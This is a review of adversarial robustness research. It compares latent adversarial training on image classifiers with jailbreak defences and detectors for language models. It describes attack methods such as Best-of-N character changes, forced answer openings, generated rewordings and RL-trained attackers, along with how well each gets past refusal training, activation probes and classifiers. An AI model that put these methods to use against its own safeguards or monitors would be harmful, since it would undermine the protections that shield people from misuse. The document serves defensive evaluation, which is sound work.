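Kumari, Singh and colleagues applied latent adversarial training to image classifiers in *Harnessing the Vulnerability of Latent Layers in Adversarially Trained Models* (2019), five years before Casper and colleagues published their version. They started with networks that had already had ordinary adversarial training, and found that small changes to inner-layer activations still caused many errors.

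To decide how large a perturbation to allow at layer *i*, they measured how much adversarial images changed the activations there:

$$\varepsilon_i \propto \mathrm{mean}_x\,\big\|f_i(x_{\text{adv}})-f_i(x)\big\|_\infty$$

Here *f*ᵢ is the part of the network up to layer *i*, and the double bars stand for the largest change to any single activation. They then continued training with a weighted sum of two losses:

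$$L = \omega\,L_{\text{image attacked}} + (1-\omega)\,L_{\text{activations attacked}}$$

The best setting for CIFAR-10 was ω = 0.2, so most of the weight was on the attacked activations. Two passes through the training images were enough. The table compares this with continuing ordinary adversarial training for the same time. It gives accuracy in percent under a 100-step PGD attack on the images.

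| Dataset | Ordinary adversarial training | LAT |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 46.19 | 53.04 |
| CIFAR-100 (100 classes) | 22.21 | 26.41 |
| SVHN (house numbers) | 53.52 | 59.97 |
| Restricted ImageNet | 16.04 | 20.11 |
| MNIST (digits) | 92.92 | 93.31 |

On CIFAR-10, accuracy on unmodified images also rose slightly, from 87.27% to 87.80%. Adding random noise to the activations instead of searching for a damaging change gave only 46.41% accuracy under attack, so the gain in robustness came from the search. These figures are for the layer that worked best on each dataset, which may slightly overstate the improvement.

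A year later, Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on the CIFAR-10 network and measured 49.12% accuracy, 3.92 points below the reported figure. The accuracy of Mądry and colleagues' network fell by a similar amount. AutoAttack's gradient-free attack left accuracy at 58.20%, while the best gradient attack lowered it to 49.15%. Gradient attacks normally lower accuracy more than gradient-free ones, so there is no sign that LAT had merely obfuscated the gradients.

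The advantage over ordinary adversarial training is less secure. Under AutoAttack, LAT leads the network of Mądry and colleagues by about 5 points, rather than the nearly 7 that Kumari and colleagues reported over their own baseline. Another network with only ordinary adversarial training scored 49.25%, slightly more than the LAT network, and RobustBench ranks the two 75th and 76th out of 98. Their architectures differ, so the comparison is not exact, but it suggests that other design choices matter as much as perturbing activations.

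Most of the reported robustness survived an independent test, which is encouraging for latent adversarial training (LAT) in one respect. However, AutoAttack is not adapted to LAT, and RobustBench lists no stronger attack on this network. Kumari and colleagues also kept attacking the images during training, whereas ReFAT perturbs only activations, so their results can't show how well a network trained only on altered activations would resist altered images.

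### Image robustness in 2026

The best CIFAR-10 network on RobustBench, from *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (2024), correctly classifies 93.68% of unmodified images and 73.71% of attacked ones. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) still ranks it first. Its accuracy under attack is about 30 points higher than that of the network by Mądry and colleagues, but it still misclassifies about a quarter of these small images when an attacker makes changes that are hard to see. With 100 classes instead of ten, the best accuracy under attack on RobustBench is 42.66%.

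The leading network is large and was trained with 300 million synthetic images. *Adversarial Robustness Limits* predicts that as networks and training sets grow, accuracy under attack will level off near 90%. People also score about 90%, because roughly a tenth of the attacked images no longer fit their original label. The paper predicts that matching human accuracy would take about 10³⁰ operations, or some 3,000 years on 25,000 of the GPUs common in 2024.

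Robust models also tend to be less accurate on unmodified images. Bunzel (2026), in *VanillaBench*, compared 186 of them with ordinary models. Where figures existed for exactly the same architecture, the accuracy gap averaged 4.0 to 14.0 points, depending on the dataset and the type of perturbation.

Standard tests have become less reliable as researchers design new defences that pass them. Bunzel gives the highest CIFAR-10 accuracy under attack as 75.28%, which is the top network's score on AutoAttack. RobustBench lowers that network's score to 73.10%, and its rank to second, because of an attack adapted to its design. Another network fell from 71.28% to 64.20% when RobustBench added attacks built on the simpler network it was made from. Newer defences that change activations need similar checks. *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation* (2026) reports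 a gain of 4.99 points on CIFAR-10, but measures it with common gradient attacks.

### How far the comparison holds

Researchers can compute the size of a change to an image, so they can state exactly which attacks a defence should withstand and sometimes prove that it does. Croce and Hein tested one MNIST network with a proven accuracy of at least 93.32% under any change within the permitted size. Its accuracy under AutoAttack was 93.96%, so no future attack within that limit can lower the figure by more than 0.64 points. Such proofs are much harder for more complicated images. A CIFAR-10 network with a proven accuracy of 32.24% under attack correctly classifies only 44.73% of unmodified images.

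Jailbreaks have no comparable limit. A role-play story may share almost no words with the plain request, and there is no agreed way to list all the prompts that ask for the same harmful thing. *Position* (2025), an opinion paper, argues that robustness is less clearly defined, harder to achieve and harder to evaluate for language models than for image classifiers.

Latent adversarial training brings back a limit on perturbation size, but applies it to activations. Kumari and colleagues could set theirs from how much a strong image attack changed each layer's activations. Someone training a language model could measure known jailbreaks in the same way, but the resulting limit might be too small to cover new ones.

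Adversarial text is also harder to search for than adversarial pixels. Thermometer encoding only appeared to make the search harder, because the pixels behind the encoding could still change gradually. A person typing a prompt can only use whole tokens, so the harder search gives a language model some real protection. But it also makes a failed gradient attack weaker evidence of robustness. People and other language models can write jailbreaks without gradients, which is one reason Nasr and colleagues recommend including human attackers in tests.

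When a random search beats a gradient-based attack on an image classifier, it suggests that the defence obfuscates gradients. This warning sign is less useful here. A random search succeeded far more often than GCG, which is gradient-based, against the Llama-3 ReFAT model of Yi and colleagues, but it had also done far better than GCG against the undefended model. The gap may therefore only show that GCG is a weak attack.

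In other ways the image record may be too pessimistic. Most of the re-tests gave the attacker full access to a network that never changed. A company that hosts a language model can keep the weights secret, watch for suspicious users and update the defence after an attack. But secrecy alone gives little protection, at least for images. In *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples*, Zhang, Peetathawatchai and colleagues (2026) used decade-old techniques to make commercial models misread altered pictures, without access to the models' weights. In two groups of tests on six models, the attacks succeeded between 22% and 100% of the time.

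A chatbot's defences also have to meet a higher standard than an image classifier's. An accuracy of 74% under attack is the best result on CIFAR-10, but a chatbot that refused only 74% of harmful requests under attack would not be secure. Someone who wants a harmful answer can keep rewording the request until one version works.

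## Tests by attackers who adapt

Researchers have tested language-model defences against attackers of very different strengths. The table sorts these tests into five grades, with the weakest attackers first.

| Attacker | What the attacker does | Defences tested |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed prompts | Sends prompts written without reference to the defence | LAT and related defences |
| Re-run attack | Runs a standard attack program afresh on the defended model | LAT and related defences |
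| Large sample | Sends up to thousands of versions of each request | LAT and related defences |
| Trained attacker | Trains a language model to beat one particular defence | Mostly related defences |
| Skilled people | Talk to the defended model and change tactics as they go | LAT and related defences |

A re-run attack is not adaptive in Nasr and colleagues' sense. The order of the grades is only a rough guide, because a simple attack that uses something the defence's training didn't cover can succeed where a more sophisticated one fails.

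### Fixed prompts and re-run attacks

Coalson and Hong tested the same models with both fixed prompts and re-run attacks, and LAT appeared much more effective against the fixed prompts. On their five undefended models, the hand-written templates of HumanJailbreaks and the rewriting attack PAIR had similar average success rates, 20% and 24%. Against LAT versions of these models, the templates succeeded 0.1% of the time. PAIR, which the researchers ran again on each defended model, succeeded 9.3% of the time, more than a third of its rate on the undefended models. Some of the gap between the two attacks may come from PAIR's tailored wording rather than from running it again.

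CAT, which perturbs token embeddings, is a more extreme example. On Llama-2-7B, it lowered the templates' success rate from 1.1% to 0.3% but raised PAIR's from 11.0% to 31.0%. Tests that used only the templates would not have shown this increase.

A fixed test can also be too weak to show whether a defense works. Coalson and Hong disguised harmful requests with three simple text transformations, which succeeded only 1.3% of the time on the undefended models. The fall to 0.1% after fail-closed training is therefore weak evidence of robustness. *A Layered Input-Output Defense for Open-Weight Language Models under Adaptive Jailbreak Attack* (Bayoumi, Razavi-Far and Hallaji, 2026) sets aside two standard collections of harmful requests because undefended models fulfilled only 0.7% of one and 2.2% of the other.

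### The value of more tries

Bayoumi and colleagues then measured the effect of letting an attacker try again. They first sent each defended model one fixed prompt for each of 300 harmful requests. Next, they gave a second language model up to ten tries at each request and let it read every reply before writing the next prompt.

They did not test LAT or any other defence that changes a model's weights. Their self-reminder adds an instruction to decline harmful requests, and spotlighting marks the user's message as data that the model should not obey. A layered defence combines the two and has the model check its own answer. The table gives attack success rates in percent.

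| Defence | Qwen2.5-7B, fixed prompt | Qwen2.5-7B, ten tries | Llama-3.1-8B, fixed prompt | Llama-3.1-8B, ten tries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 34.0 | 74.3 | 21.7 | 47.7 |
| Self-reminder | 23.3 | 60.3 | 8.0 | 16.3 |
| Spotlighting | 20.3 | 56.7 | 7.0 | 31.3 |
| Layered | 9.7 | 45.0 | 4.0 | 11.7 |

On Llama-3.1-8B, fixed prompts showed no real difference between the self-reminder and spotlighting, but when attackers had ten tries, spotlighting was nearly twice as easy to beat. A fixed test can therefore mislead a developer about how safe a defence is and which one to choose.

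The attacker gained little from reading the replies. On a sample of 100 requests to Qwen, it succeeded on 72 against the undefended model and 48 against the layered defence. When the researchers hid the replies and told it only that each try had failed, it succeeded on 70 and 41. Neither difference was statistically significant. Most of the gain came from repeated attempts, so vague refusals that give the attacker no information would have helped little.

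The attacker succeeded on 74% of requests within ten tries. If each try had an independent 34% chance of success on every request, that figure would be about 98% (1 − 0.66¹⁰). The gap suggests that some requests are much harder than others.

To compare attackers with different budgets, researchers can estimate the effect of a small budget from a larger set of tries. *All you need to break LLMs are Black-Box, Adapting, Efficient, Transferable, Harmful* (2026), an attack study whose targets include LAT, does this with a standard formula. If *k* of *m* tries at a request succeeded, the expected success rate with *n* tries is

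$$1-\binom{m-k}{n}\Big/\binom{m}{n}$$

The fraction is the chance that *n* tries drawn at random from the *m* include none of the successful ones. Suppose the defence blocked 98 of 100 tries. The chance of at least one success would then be 2% with one try, 19% with ten, and 75% with fifty, so the defence may give little protection from someone who can send fifty prompts.

### Thousands of tries against LAT

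Coalson and Hong tested LAT itself with many more tries. They used Best-of-N, an attack that randomly changes the characters in a request and keeps sending new versions until one works. It doesn't use earlier replies to choose later changes. The table gives the percentage of requests for which the attack had succeeded after 1,200 and 7,200 tries.

| Training | Llama-2-7B, 1,200 tries | Llama-2-7B, 7,200 tries | Gemma-2-2B, 1,200 tries | Gemma-2-2B, 7,200 tries |
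|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 91.4 | 98.0 | 73.9 | 82.0 |
| Refusals after harmful openings | 40.7 | 58.0 | 7.8 | 12.0 |
| CAT | 17.3 | 22.0 | 32.9 | 48.0 |
| LAT | 9.6 | 20.0 | 6.0 | 10.0 |
| DeepRefusal | 11.7 | 24.0 | 1.3 | 8.0 |
| Fail-closed | 8.4 | 14.0 | 7.5 | 12.0 |

LAT kept most of its protection, but the 20% success rate reached by random changes is much less reassuring when compared with the six standard jailbreaks, which succeeded against the LAT version of Llama-2-7B only 1.3% of the time on average.

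The success rate against this model was 18.0% after 3,600 tries, and the next 3,600 raised it by only two percentage points. Random character changes would probably fail on most of the remaining requests, even with somewhat more tries. That is encouraging, although it doesn't show whether another kind of attack would succeed on the same requests.

Fail-closed training, which makes a model keep refusing after the trainer removes several refusal directions, did better than LAT on Llama-2-7B but slightly worse on Gemma-2-2B. Every rate at 7,200 tries is a multiple of 2%, which would fit a test of 50 requests. If so, 20% and 14% are ten and seven requests, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Both methods did clearly better than no defence, but these results don't establish which of the two is better.

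### Forced openings

More control over the model can also make an attack stronger. People who run a downloaded model can write the first words of its answer, and some online services allow this too. Coalson and Hong forced each model to begin with the first 5 to 25 tokens of a compliant answer. Fail-closed training reduced the attack's success rate from 49.6% to 21.7%, averaged over five models and all lengths of opening.

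The rates behind this average varied widely between models. The rate was at most 5.5% for the fail-closed versions of Gemma-2-2B, Gemma-2-9B and Qwen2.5-14B, but between 83.5% and 87.5% for Llama-3-8B. Yet the fail-closed Llama-3-8B had looked like the safest model in the study, because the six standard jailbreaks succeeded against it only 0.5% of the time.

The model had also kept refusing when the researchers removed all ten directions used in its training. It had apparently learned several ways to trigger a refusal, but not how to stop once it had started answering. Having several refusal directions can't help much if none of them affects the output after the first few words.

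LAT seems to protect Llama-3-8B far better here. Sheshadri et al. and *Beyond Surface Alignment* both report attack success rates of at most 6.8% against LAT versions of it, although they used different tests. This may be because targeted LAT trains the model to give a whole harmful answer a low probability, including the later words when the earlier ones are already in place, and so trains it to stop partway.

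### Plain rewording

Forced openings and thousands of tries are unusual conditions, but anyone can rephrase a request. Hu, Dornbusch and colleagues (2026), in *Closing the Distribution Gap in Adversarial Training for LLMs*, argue that adversarial training leaves models open to such rephrasing. They cite earlier studies in which translating a request into a less common language or putting it in the past tense led models to answer requests they would otherwise have refused.

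Their explanation starts from the min-max formula for adversarial training, in which the trainer tries to lower the average worst-case loss. Ideally, that average would cover all the prompts and answers that occur in real language. Hu and colleagues call this ideal average the population risk, *R*<sub>pop</sub>. The trainer can't compute it, so it averages over a finite training set instead. That leaves two sources of error:

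- **Optimisation error.** The trainer's search may miss the worst perturbation near a training prompt.
- **Approximation error.** The training prompts may represent the full range of prompts badly.

Hu and colleagues argue that researchers have worked mostly on reducing the optimisation error. A better search for perturbations around a plainly worded request can make a model more robust near that request, but it may not prepare the model for a very different wording of it.

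### Training on generated prompts

Hu and colleagues generate many more prompts to reduce the approximation error. Ordinary language models write from left to right, so they are good at producing an answer to a given prompt. A diffusion language model can fill gaps anywhere in a text, so it can start from a harmful answer and fill in prompts that might have led to it.

Distributional adversarial training (DAT) takes 100 harmful requests and generates 1,000 prompts for each. It keeps the 16 that work best on the model it is meant to protect. It then perturbs the token embeddings of these prompts, as in CAT, and trains the model to refuse.

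A theorem supports the choice of a generator. Write *R*<sub>diff</sub> for the same risk averaged over generated prompts instead of real ones. Then

$$\big|R_{\text{pop}}(\theta)-R_{\text{diff}}(\theta)\big|\le 2M\varepsilon$$

In this formula, *M* is a limit on the size of the loss. For each harmful answer, ε compares the distribution of generated prompts with the distribution of real ones, and it averages the difference over answers. The difference is measured by total variation distance, which is the largest gap between the probabilities that the two distributions assign to any one set of prompts. If *M* is 5 and ε is 0.1, the two risks differ by at most 1.

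In the proof, turning one distribution into the other means moving a share ε of the probability from some prompts to others. The loss on the new prompts can differ from the loss on the old ones by at most 2*M*, so the average loss changes by at most 2*M*ε.

This bound explains why a more realistic generator should help, but it guarantees little in practice. It takes ε as given and doesn't show that the generated prompts are close to real ones. The loss contains logarithms of probabilities, which can become arbitrarily large, so *M* may be large too. And because the theorem compares prompts for the same harmful answers, it doesn't cover harmful requests missing from the training set.

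### LAT against generated rewordings

Hu and colleagues tested Llama-3-8B with 100 requests from JailbreakBench, a standard collection. They tested rewording with prompts generated by a diffusion model. This attack needs no access to the defended model's weights or gradients. They did not run their own translation or past-tense attacks.

The comparison included LAT and three related defences: CAT, MixAT and circuit breakers. MixAT combines CAT's perturbations with GCG-optimised prompts. Circuit breakers train a model to divert its activations when it begins to process harmful material, so that it produces nonsense. The table gives attack success rates in percent. "Any attack" is the share of requests for which at least one attack succeeded, and the last column measures helpfulness on XSTest.

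| Training | GCG | PAIR | Best-of-N | Generated rewordings | Any attack | XSTest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39 | 30 | 99 | 98 | 100 | 66.0 |
| CAT | 4 | 13 | 0 | 88 | 88 | 46.4 |
| LAT | 9 | 15 | 0 | 94 | 94 | 44.4 |
| Circuit breakers | 3 | 9 | 56 | 92 | 94 | 67.2 |
| MixAT | 4 | 3 | 2 | 77 | 77 | 45.6 |
| Generated prompts without perturbations | 20 | 13 | 88 | 23 | 88 | 53.6 |
| DAT | 8 | 8 | 0 | 32 | 36 | 46.4 |

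LAT withstood all of the random changes made by Best-of-N and most of the GCG and PAIR attacks, but rewording succeeded on 94 of 100 requests. This is strong evidence against the idea that perturbed activations can stand in for all the prompts a trainer didn't foresee. We can't tell from the success rates whether the rewordings suppressed the refusal direction. Either way, attackers could get past LAT with little effort, so the premise that no practical attack remains was false for this model.

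The second-to-last row shows a direct test of the two-error explanation, in which the model was trained on generated prompts without perturbations. This greatly reduced the success of rewording but left the model highly vulnerable to Best-of-N. Training with perturbations but no generated prompts, as in CAT, reduced the success of Best-of-N but left the model vulnerable to rewording. DAT needed both to do reasonably well against every attack.

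DAT's result on rewording probably overstates its robustness, because its training prompts came from the same kind of generator as the test prompts. The requests themselves were different, but a person rephrasing them by hand might find wordings that such generators tend not to produce. On Qwen2.5-14B, DAT lowered the share of requests on which at least one attack succeeded to 18%, compared with 93% for CAT. The researchers did not test LAT on that model.

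Training on 16 prompts for each request instead of 1 also helped, cutting the success rate of rewording on Llama-3-8B from 54% to 22%. In another experiment, the researchers trained one model on the 16 most effective prompts for each request and another on the 16 least effective. Rewording succeeded 22% of the time against the first and 61% against the second, so a single effective prompt per request, at 54%, was better than 16 ineffective ones.

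Hu and colleagues conclude that the training prompts must resemble those that naturally lead to harmful answers, but their experiment supports a narrower conclusion. They chose the prompts by how well they worked on the model being trained, so the useful prompts may have helped only because they exposed that model's weaknesses.

### Matching activations

DAT widens the range of prompts around which the trainer perturbs the model. *Mitigating Adaptive Attacks against Reasoning Models with Activation Consistency Training* (Shah, Brinkmann and Angell, 2026) uses no perturbations. It pairs each plain harmful request with a jailbreak version and trains the model to process the jailbreak as the original model processed the plain request.

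The two prompts may have no words in common, but both end with the same few formatting tokens, usually about six, which mark the end of the user's message and the start of the answer. Activation consistency training compares the activations there:

$$L=\sum_{l}\sum_{t}\Big\|\mathbf{h}_\theta^{(l,t)}(x_{\text{jailbreak}})-\mathbf{h}_{\text{original}}^{(l,t)}(x_{\text{plain}})\Big\|^2$$

The sum covers every layer *l* and every shared token *t*. If jailbreaks work by moving activations away from those of a plainly harmful request, this loss trains the model to move them back. A similar term for harmless requests helps preserve normal behaviour.

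For comparison, Shah and colleagues trained other models on the same pairs but supervised their outputs instead. Given the jailbreak, these models learned to reproduce the original model's response to the plain request. Neither method is LAT, since neither searches for a harmful change to the activations, but comparing them tests whether supervising activations has any advantage over supervising outputs.

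### An attacker trained for each defence

Shah and colleagues applied both methods to five reasoning models, which write out a long chain of reasoning before they answer. They then used reinforcement learning to train a separate 7-billion-parameter language model to attack each defended model. Each attacker wrote prompts, received the replies, and got a higher reward when an automatic judge rated a reply as more harmful. Training used 15 requests. In the test, each attacker had 40 tries at each request, and 85 of the requests had not appeared in training.

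The table compares these attackers with a set of fixed jailbreaks. It gives success rates in percent.

| Model | Attack | Undefended | Trained on activations | Trained on outputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B | Fixed | 12.2 | 4.5 | 0.0 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | Trained | 94 | 1 | 1 |
| Qwen3-8B | Fixed | 62.6 | 0.0 | 18.4 |
| Qwen3-8B | Trained | 100 | 0 | 30 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | Fixed | 63.2 | 2.4 | 51.0 |
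| Qwen3-1.7B | Trained | 100 | 14 | 36 |
| Gemma-4-E4B | Fixed | 73.5 | 11.2 | 14.3 |
| Gemma-4-E4B | Trained | 88 | 33 | 57 |
| Phi-4-reasoning | Fixed | 30.0 | 1.0 | 0.0 |
| Phi-4-reasoning | Trained | 97 | 0 | 15.3 |

On GPT-OSS-20B, training on activations cut the attack success rate from 94% to 1%, but training on outputs did equally well, so this result doesn't favor activations. Activation training did better on the other four models, where trained attacks succeeded 15 to 30 percentage points less often than they did after output training. On Phi-4-reasoning, a test using only fixed prompts would have missed this advantage, because output training looked marginally better on those prompts.

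This advantage came with a larger drop on MMLU, a general knowledge test. Training on activations lowered scores by 2.7 to 7.9 points, while training on outputs lowered them by 0.4 to 2.4. On GPT-OSS-20B, where the two methods gave equal protection, training on activations lowered the score from 83.1% to 75.2%, and training on outputs lowered it to 80.7%. A fairer comparison would adjust both methods until they lowered MMLU scores by the same amount. MMLU is also a poor measure of over-refusal.

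### How strong the trained attackers were

An attacker trained against a defence can still be weak. Against the version of Qwen3-1.7B trained on outputs, the trained attacker succeeded on 36% of requests, while the fixed prompts had succeeded on 51.0%, so it must have missed some existing approaches.

Each attacker sent only about 1,800 prompts during training, far fewer than the 256,000 queries GCG uses to optimise a single suffix. Shah and colleagues acknowledge that attackers who can compute gradients through the defended model might succeed where theirs failed. The attackers' low success rates are good evidence that the model resists adaptive attackers with small budgets, but not that it resists those with large ones.

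Against the output-trained Phi-4-reasoning, the attacker succeeded on 67% of the 15 requests it had practised on but only 6% of the others. The overall figure of 15.3% therefore understates the danger from someone who practises on the one request they want answered. The activation-trained version resisted attacks on both sets, but the attacker's true success rate on practised requests could be as high as 20%, because only 15 were tested.

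The same kind of training worked less well against prompt injection, in which instructions hidden in a document or other data take over a model. Attackers trained for that task still beat the activation-trained models in 37% to 96% of cases, with only eight tries each. On GPT-OSS-20B, output training did better than activation training against fixed injections but worse against the trained attacker, so choosing a defence by the fixed test would again have been a mistake.

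### One direction that still controls refusal

To see why training on activations helped, Shah and colleagues replaced the defended models' reasoning with reasoning that had led the undefended model to comply. The activation-trained models still refused at least 98% of the time, while output training no longer protected most models. On Qwen3-8B, the researchers also forced the answer to begin with the first sentence of a compliant one, and the activation-trained model still refused all 82 requests. Its refusal seems to be determined before the reasoning starts and to persist through what follows.

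Averaging the changes that training had made to the activations gave one direction for each layer. Adding this direction to the original Qwen3-8B made it refuse almost every jailbreak, and subtracting it from the defended model made it comply with most of them. The effect was strongest in Qwen3-8B. Both interventions also worked in Qwen3-1.7B, but only partly in the other three models.

This result complicates the case for redundancy. A trained attacker with 40 tries per request never jailbroke the defended Qwen3-8B, even though the model still had the kind of single point of failure that Coalson and Hong try to remove. A direction that an experimenter can switch off inside the model may be hard to suppress with a prompt. An attacker with access to gradients could target it directly, but this has not been tested.

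### Broader attacks and human testers

Nasr and colleagues adapted their attacks to each of 12 defences, including circuit breakers but not LAT. They bypassed all 12, most of them more than 90% of the time. *LLM Defenses Are Not Robust to Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks Yet* (Li, Han and colleagues, 2024) had earlier tested LAT against skilled human attackers. Over several turns of conversation with a LAT version of Llama-3-8B, these testers obtained harmful answers to 75.4% of requests, compared with 10.0% for six automated attacks combined.

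## Jailbreak detectors and deployed systems

A jailbreak detector reads a model's activations during a conversation and flags those that look harmful, without changing the model's weights. If different jailbreaks produce the same internal pattern, a detector trained without any jailbreaks should still detect them, so detectors offer another test of the convergence claim. Developers also use detectors to protect released models.

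### A detector trained without jailbreaks

In *Tracing the Dynamics of Refusal*, Hu, Wang and colleagues (2026) first looked for the point in a prompt where refusal begins. They ran a model on pairs such as "How to make a bomb?" and "How to make a cake?", copied activations one position at a time from the harmful prompt into the harmless one, and checked whether the model then refused. Copying caused refusal most often in the middle layers, just after the harmful word. In Llama-3.2-3B, the refusal rate there was more than 60%, compared with about 30% at the last token of the prompt, where most studies measure the refusal direction.

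The position matters because a token's activations depend only on that token and the ones before it. Text that an attacker adds after a harmful request can suppress the refusal signal at the end of the prompt, but it can't change the activations of the request itself.

Their detector, SALO, is a small neural network that scans a band of middle layers at every token and keeps the strongest responses. They trained it on about 5,500 prompts, after removing those labelled as jailbreaks. They chose a threshold at which SALO flagged 10% of the harmless prompts in XSTest, and used that threshold for every attack. The table gives the percentage of harmful prompts detected, with a linear probe for comparison.

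| Model and detector | Plain request | Forced opening | GCG | AutoDAN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, SALO | 99.0 | 99.4 | 88.3 | 98.8 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, linear probe | 99.0 | 96.5 | 82.9 | 99.2 |
| Mistral-7B, SALO | 99.0 | 99.4 | 96.5 | 98.8 |
| Mistral-7B, linear probe | 98.7 | 68.1 | 71.0 | 32.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, SALO | 98.3 | 98.8 | 85.4 | 100.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, linear probe | 93.4 | 87.3 | 64.2 | 98.8 |

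SALO's training included none of these attacks, but GCG and forced openings are easier tests than they look. They put their text after the request, so a detector that catches the plain request still has the same evidence. AutoDAN is a harder test because most of its text comes before the request. The evaluation did not include PAIR or any other attack that rewrites the request.

SALO detects harmful requests with or without a jailbreak. Its results show that three attacks don't erase the model's early response to harm. Those attacks could still work in different ways later in the prompt, so the results don't confirm that jailbreaks share a mechanism.

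For comparison, the researchers built a detector that measures only how far the last token's activation lies along a difference-in-means direction. On Qwen2.5-7B, it caught 50.4% of plain requests and none of the GCG prompts. This fits Arditi and colleagues' finding about adversarial suffixes. But the same kind of detector caught only 13.3% of plain requests on Llama-3.1-8B, so it was unreliable even without an attack.

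A false-positive rate of 10% would be far too high for a public chatbot. Ordinary prompts should trigger SALO less often than XSTest prompts, which resemble harmful requests, but Hu, Wang and colleagues did not measure this. They used 70 requests to test an attack optimised against both the model and SALO. Detection fell from 98.6% to 84.3%, and only one prompt both escaped detection and produced an answer they counted as harmful. But the attack ran for 50 steps, a tenth of GCG's usual number, so a longer attack might do better. They also warn that SALO may miss requests whose harm the model doesn't recognise.

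### Traces of style and traces of harm

Kadali and Papalexakis (2026), in *Jailbreaking Leaves a Trace*, trained classifiers to tell jailbreaks from harmless prompts using the activations of eight models. The two groups were easy to separate in the early layers and remained so in later ones. The classifiers learned from labelled examples of both, so this does not test whether a detector can work without jailbreaks in its training data. The jailbreaks in a later test also came from the same collection as the training jailbreaks and included no GCG or PAIR prompts.

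The classifiers also worked on base models, which haven't been trained to refuse. A jailbreak can't suppress a refusal mechanism that a model never learned, so the classifiers must have used something else in those models. Role-play jailbreaks differ from ordinary prompts in length and style, and any language model is likely to represent such differences. A shared representation of length and style helps to detect similar prompts, but it gives no reason to expect latent adversarial training to work.

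Kadali and Papalexakis also used the classifiers to decide which layers to skip while a model answered. In a version of Llama-3.1-8B with refusal already removed, skipping the flagged layers blocked 78 of 100 jailbreaks and left 94 of 100 harmless answers intact. They counted garbled answers as blocked, so the method may work by disrupting the model's output instead of making the model refuse.

### Google DeepMind's probes for Gemini

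In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) ran a harder test of detectors trained without jailbreaks. They trained probes on activations from Gemini 2.5 Flash to detect requests for help with cyberattacks, then tested the probes on published jailbreaks and on requests that another Gemini model had rewritten as stories. The table gives the percentage of harmful prompts each detector missed.

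| Detector | Plain requests | Published jailbreaks | Story rewrites |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, averaged over the prompt | 13.7 | 70.5 | 47.6 |
| Selected probe | 8.6 | 2.4 | 42.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash reading the text | 8.6 | 8.7 | 20.7 |

The selected probe looks for the short stretch of tokens with the strongest signal, so a long jailbreak can't dilute the evidence. It caught nearly all the published jailbreaks but missed more than 40% of the rewrites. Gemini missed only half as many rewrites when it read the text, so many of these prompts contained signs of harm that the probe failed to use. Rewriting attacks also differed from other jailbreaks in several of the activation measurements and training experiments.

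Kramár and colleagues acknowledge that their techniques do not significantly reduce the success of adaptive attacks. Google has nevertheless deployed probes informed by this work in Gemini, partly because probes need so little compute. The selected probe uses less than a ten-thousandth of the compute needed for a language model to check every prompt. Sending Gemini 2.5 Flash only the 8% of prompts with the least certain probe results gave a lower estimated error rate than using either detector alone, although the margins of error were wide.

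### Anthropic's classifiers and other systems

*Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes Anthropic's first system, which used one classifier to check prompts and another to check answers. Anthropic trained both on examples generated from written rules about what to allow and forbid. Cunningham, Peng and colleagues then found in *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use* that linear probes on a model's own activations could perform as well as a separate classifier 2% of the model's size, with almost no extra computation.

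A later system, from Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, combines the two approaches to guard Claude Sonnet 4.5. A linear probe scores every exchange while the model writes its answer. If the score is high enough, a separate classifier reads the whole exchange, and the system combines the two scores:

$$z = 0.55\,z_{\text{probe}} + 0.45\,z_{\text{classifier}}$$

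Combining the probe with a separate classifier helps because they make different mistakes. On a set of recorded jailbreak attempts, the probe's scores agreed less with a separate classifier's scores than two such classifiers' scores agreed with each other. In a month-long trial on real traffic, the probe sent about 5.5% of exchanges to the second stage, and the full system flagged 0.05% of all exchanges for refusal.

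Anthropic paid people to attack this system and three earlier ones. The testers looked for universal jailbreaks, which are single strategies that work on most requests in a subject, and used eight questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The researchers counted an attack as a high-risk vulnerability if it got a system to answer more than five of the questions in at least half the detail that an unguarded model would give.

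| System | Attempts | High-risk vulnerabilities | Relative computing cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate prompt and answer classifiers | 695,000 | 13 | 100 |
| One classifier reading both together | 226,000 | 2 | 150 |
| Two-stage classifiers | 569,000 | 5 | 27.8 |
| Probe followed by a classifier | 198,000 | 1 | 3.5 |

The reduction in compute is clear, but the gain in robustness is less certain. At the oldest system's rate, 198,000 attempts would produce 3.7 vulnerabilities on average. If vulnerabilities occurred independently, the chance of finding at most one would be about 12%. The guarded models also changed between tests, and in some cases so did the questions and payments.

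Testers spent an estimated 1,736 hours on the newest system and found only one vulnerability, after 30 hours of work. None found a strategy that got the system to answer all eight questions. Nobody in the paid programme had found such a strategy for the two-stage system either, but experts outside the programme did, with considerable effort and automated tools.

Reflection AI, another developer, has built a probe for its model Beam. In *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse*, Alfano, Stein and colleagues (2026) tested the probe on recorded attacks by an automated agent. The agent succeeded in 8.27% of its attempts, and only 0.56% of attempts succeeded without being flagged. The result looks weaker when counted by goal. The agent achieved 77 of 88 harmful goals at least once, and the probe missed at least one success for 16 of those 77. The evaluation was static, because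 the agent received no feedback from the probe while attacking Beam.

According to OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026), the company instead uses activation probes to look for misbehaviour by its own models in internal use. The probes are the first layer of the system, followed by AI reviewers, investigating agents and people.

None of these probes involves LAT, and Cunningham, Wei and colleagues mention it only as related work. A search of developers' papers on their detectors found no statement that a released model had been trained with LAT. The search did not cover system cards, which developers publish with new models, and companies may not disclose every training method.

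### How long experts need

The *Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025), from the UK government's AI Security Institute, says the institute found universal jailbreaks for every system it tested, but that the effort required has risen sharply in some cases. Its experts compared two leading systems released six months apart, using requests about biological misuse. They broke the first in 10 minutes with a publicly known method. The second required a new jailbreak and took more than seven hours, about 40 times as long.

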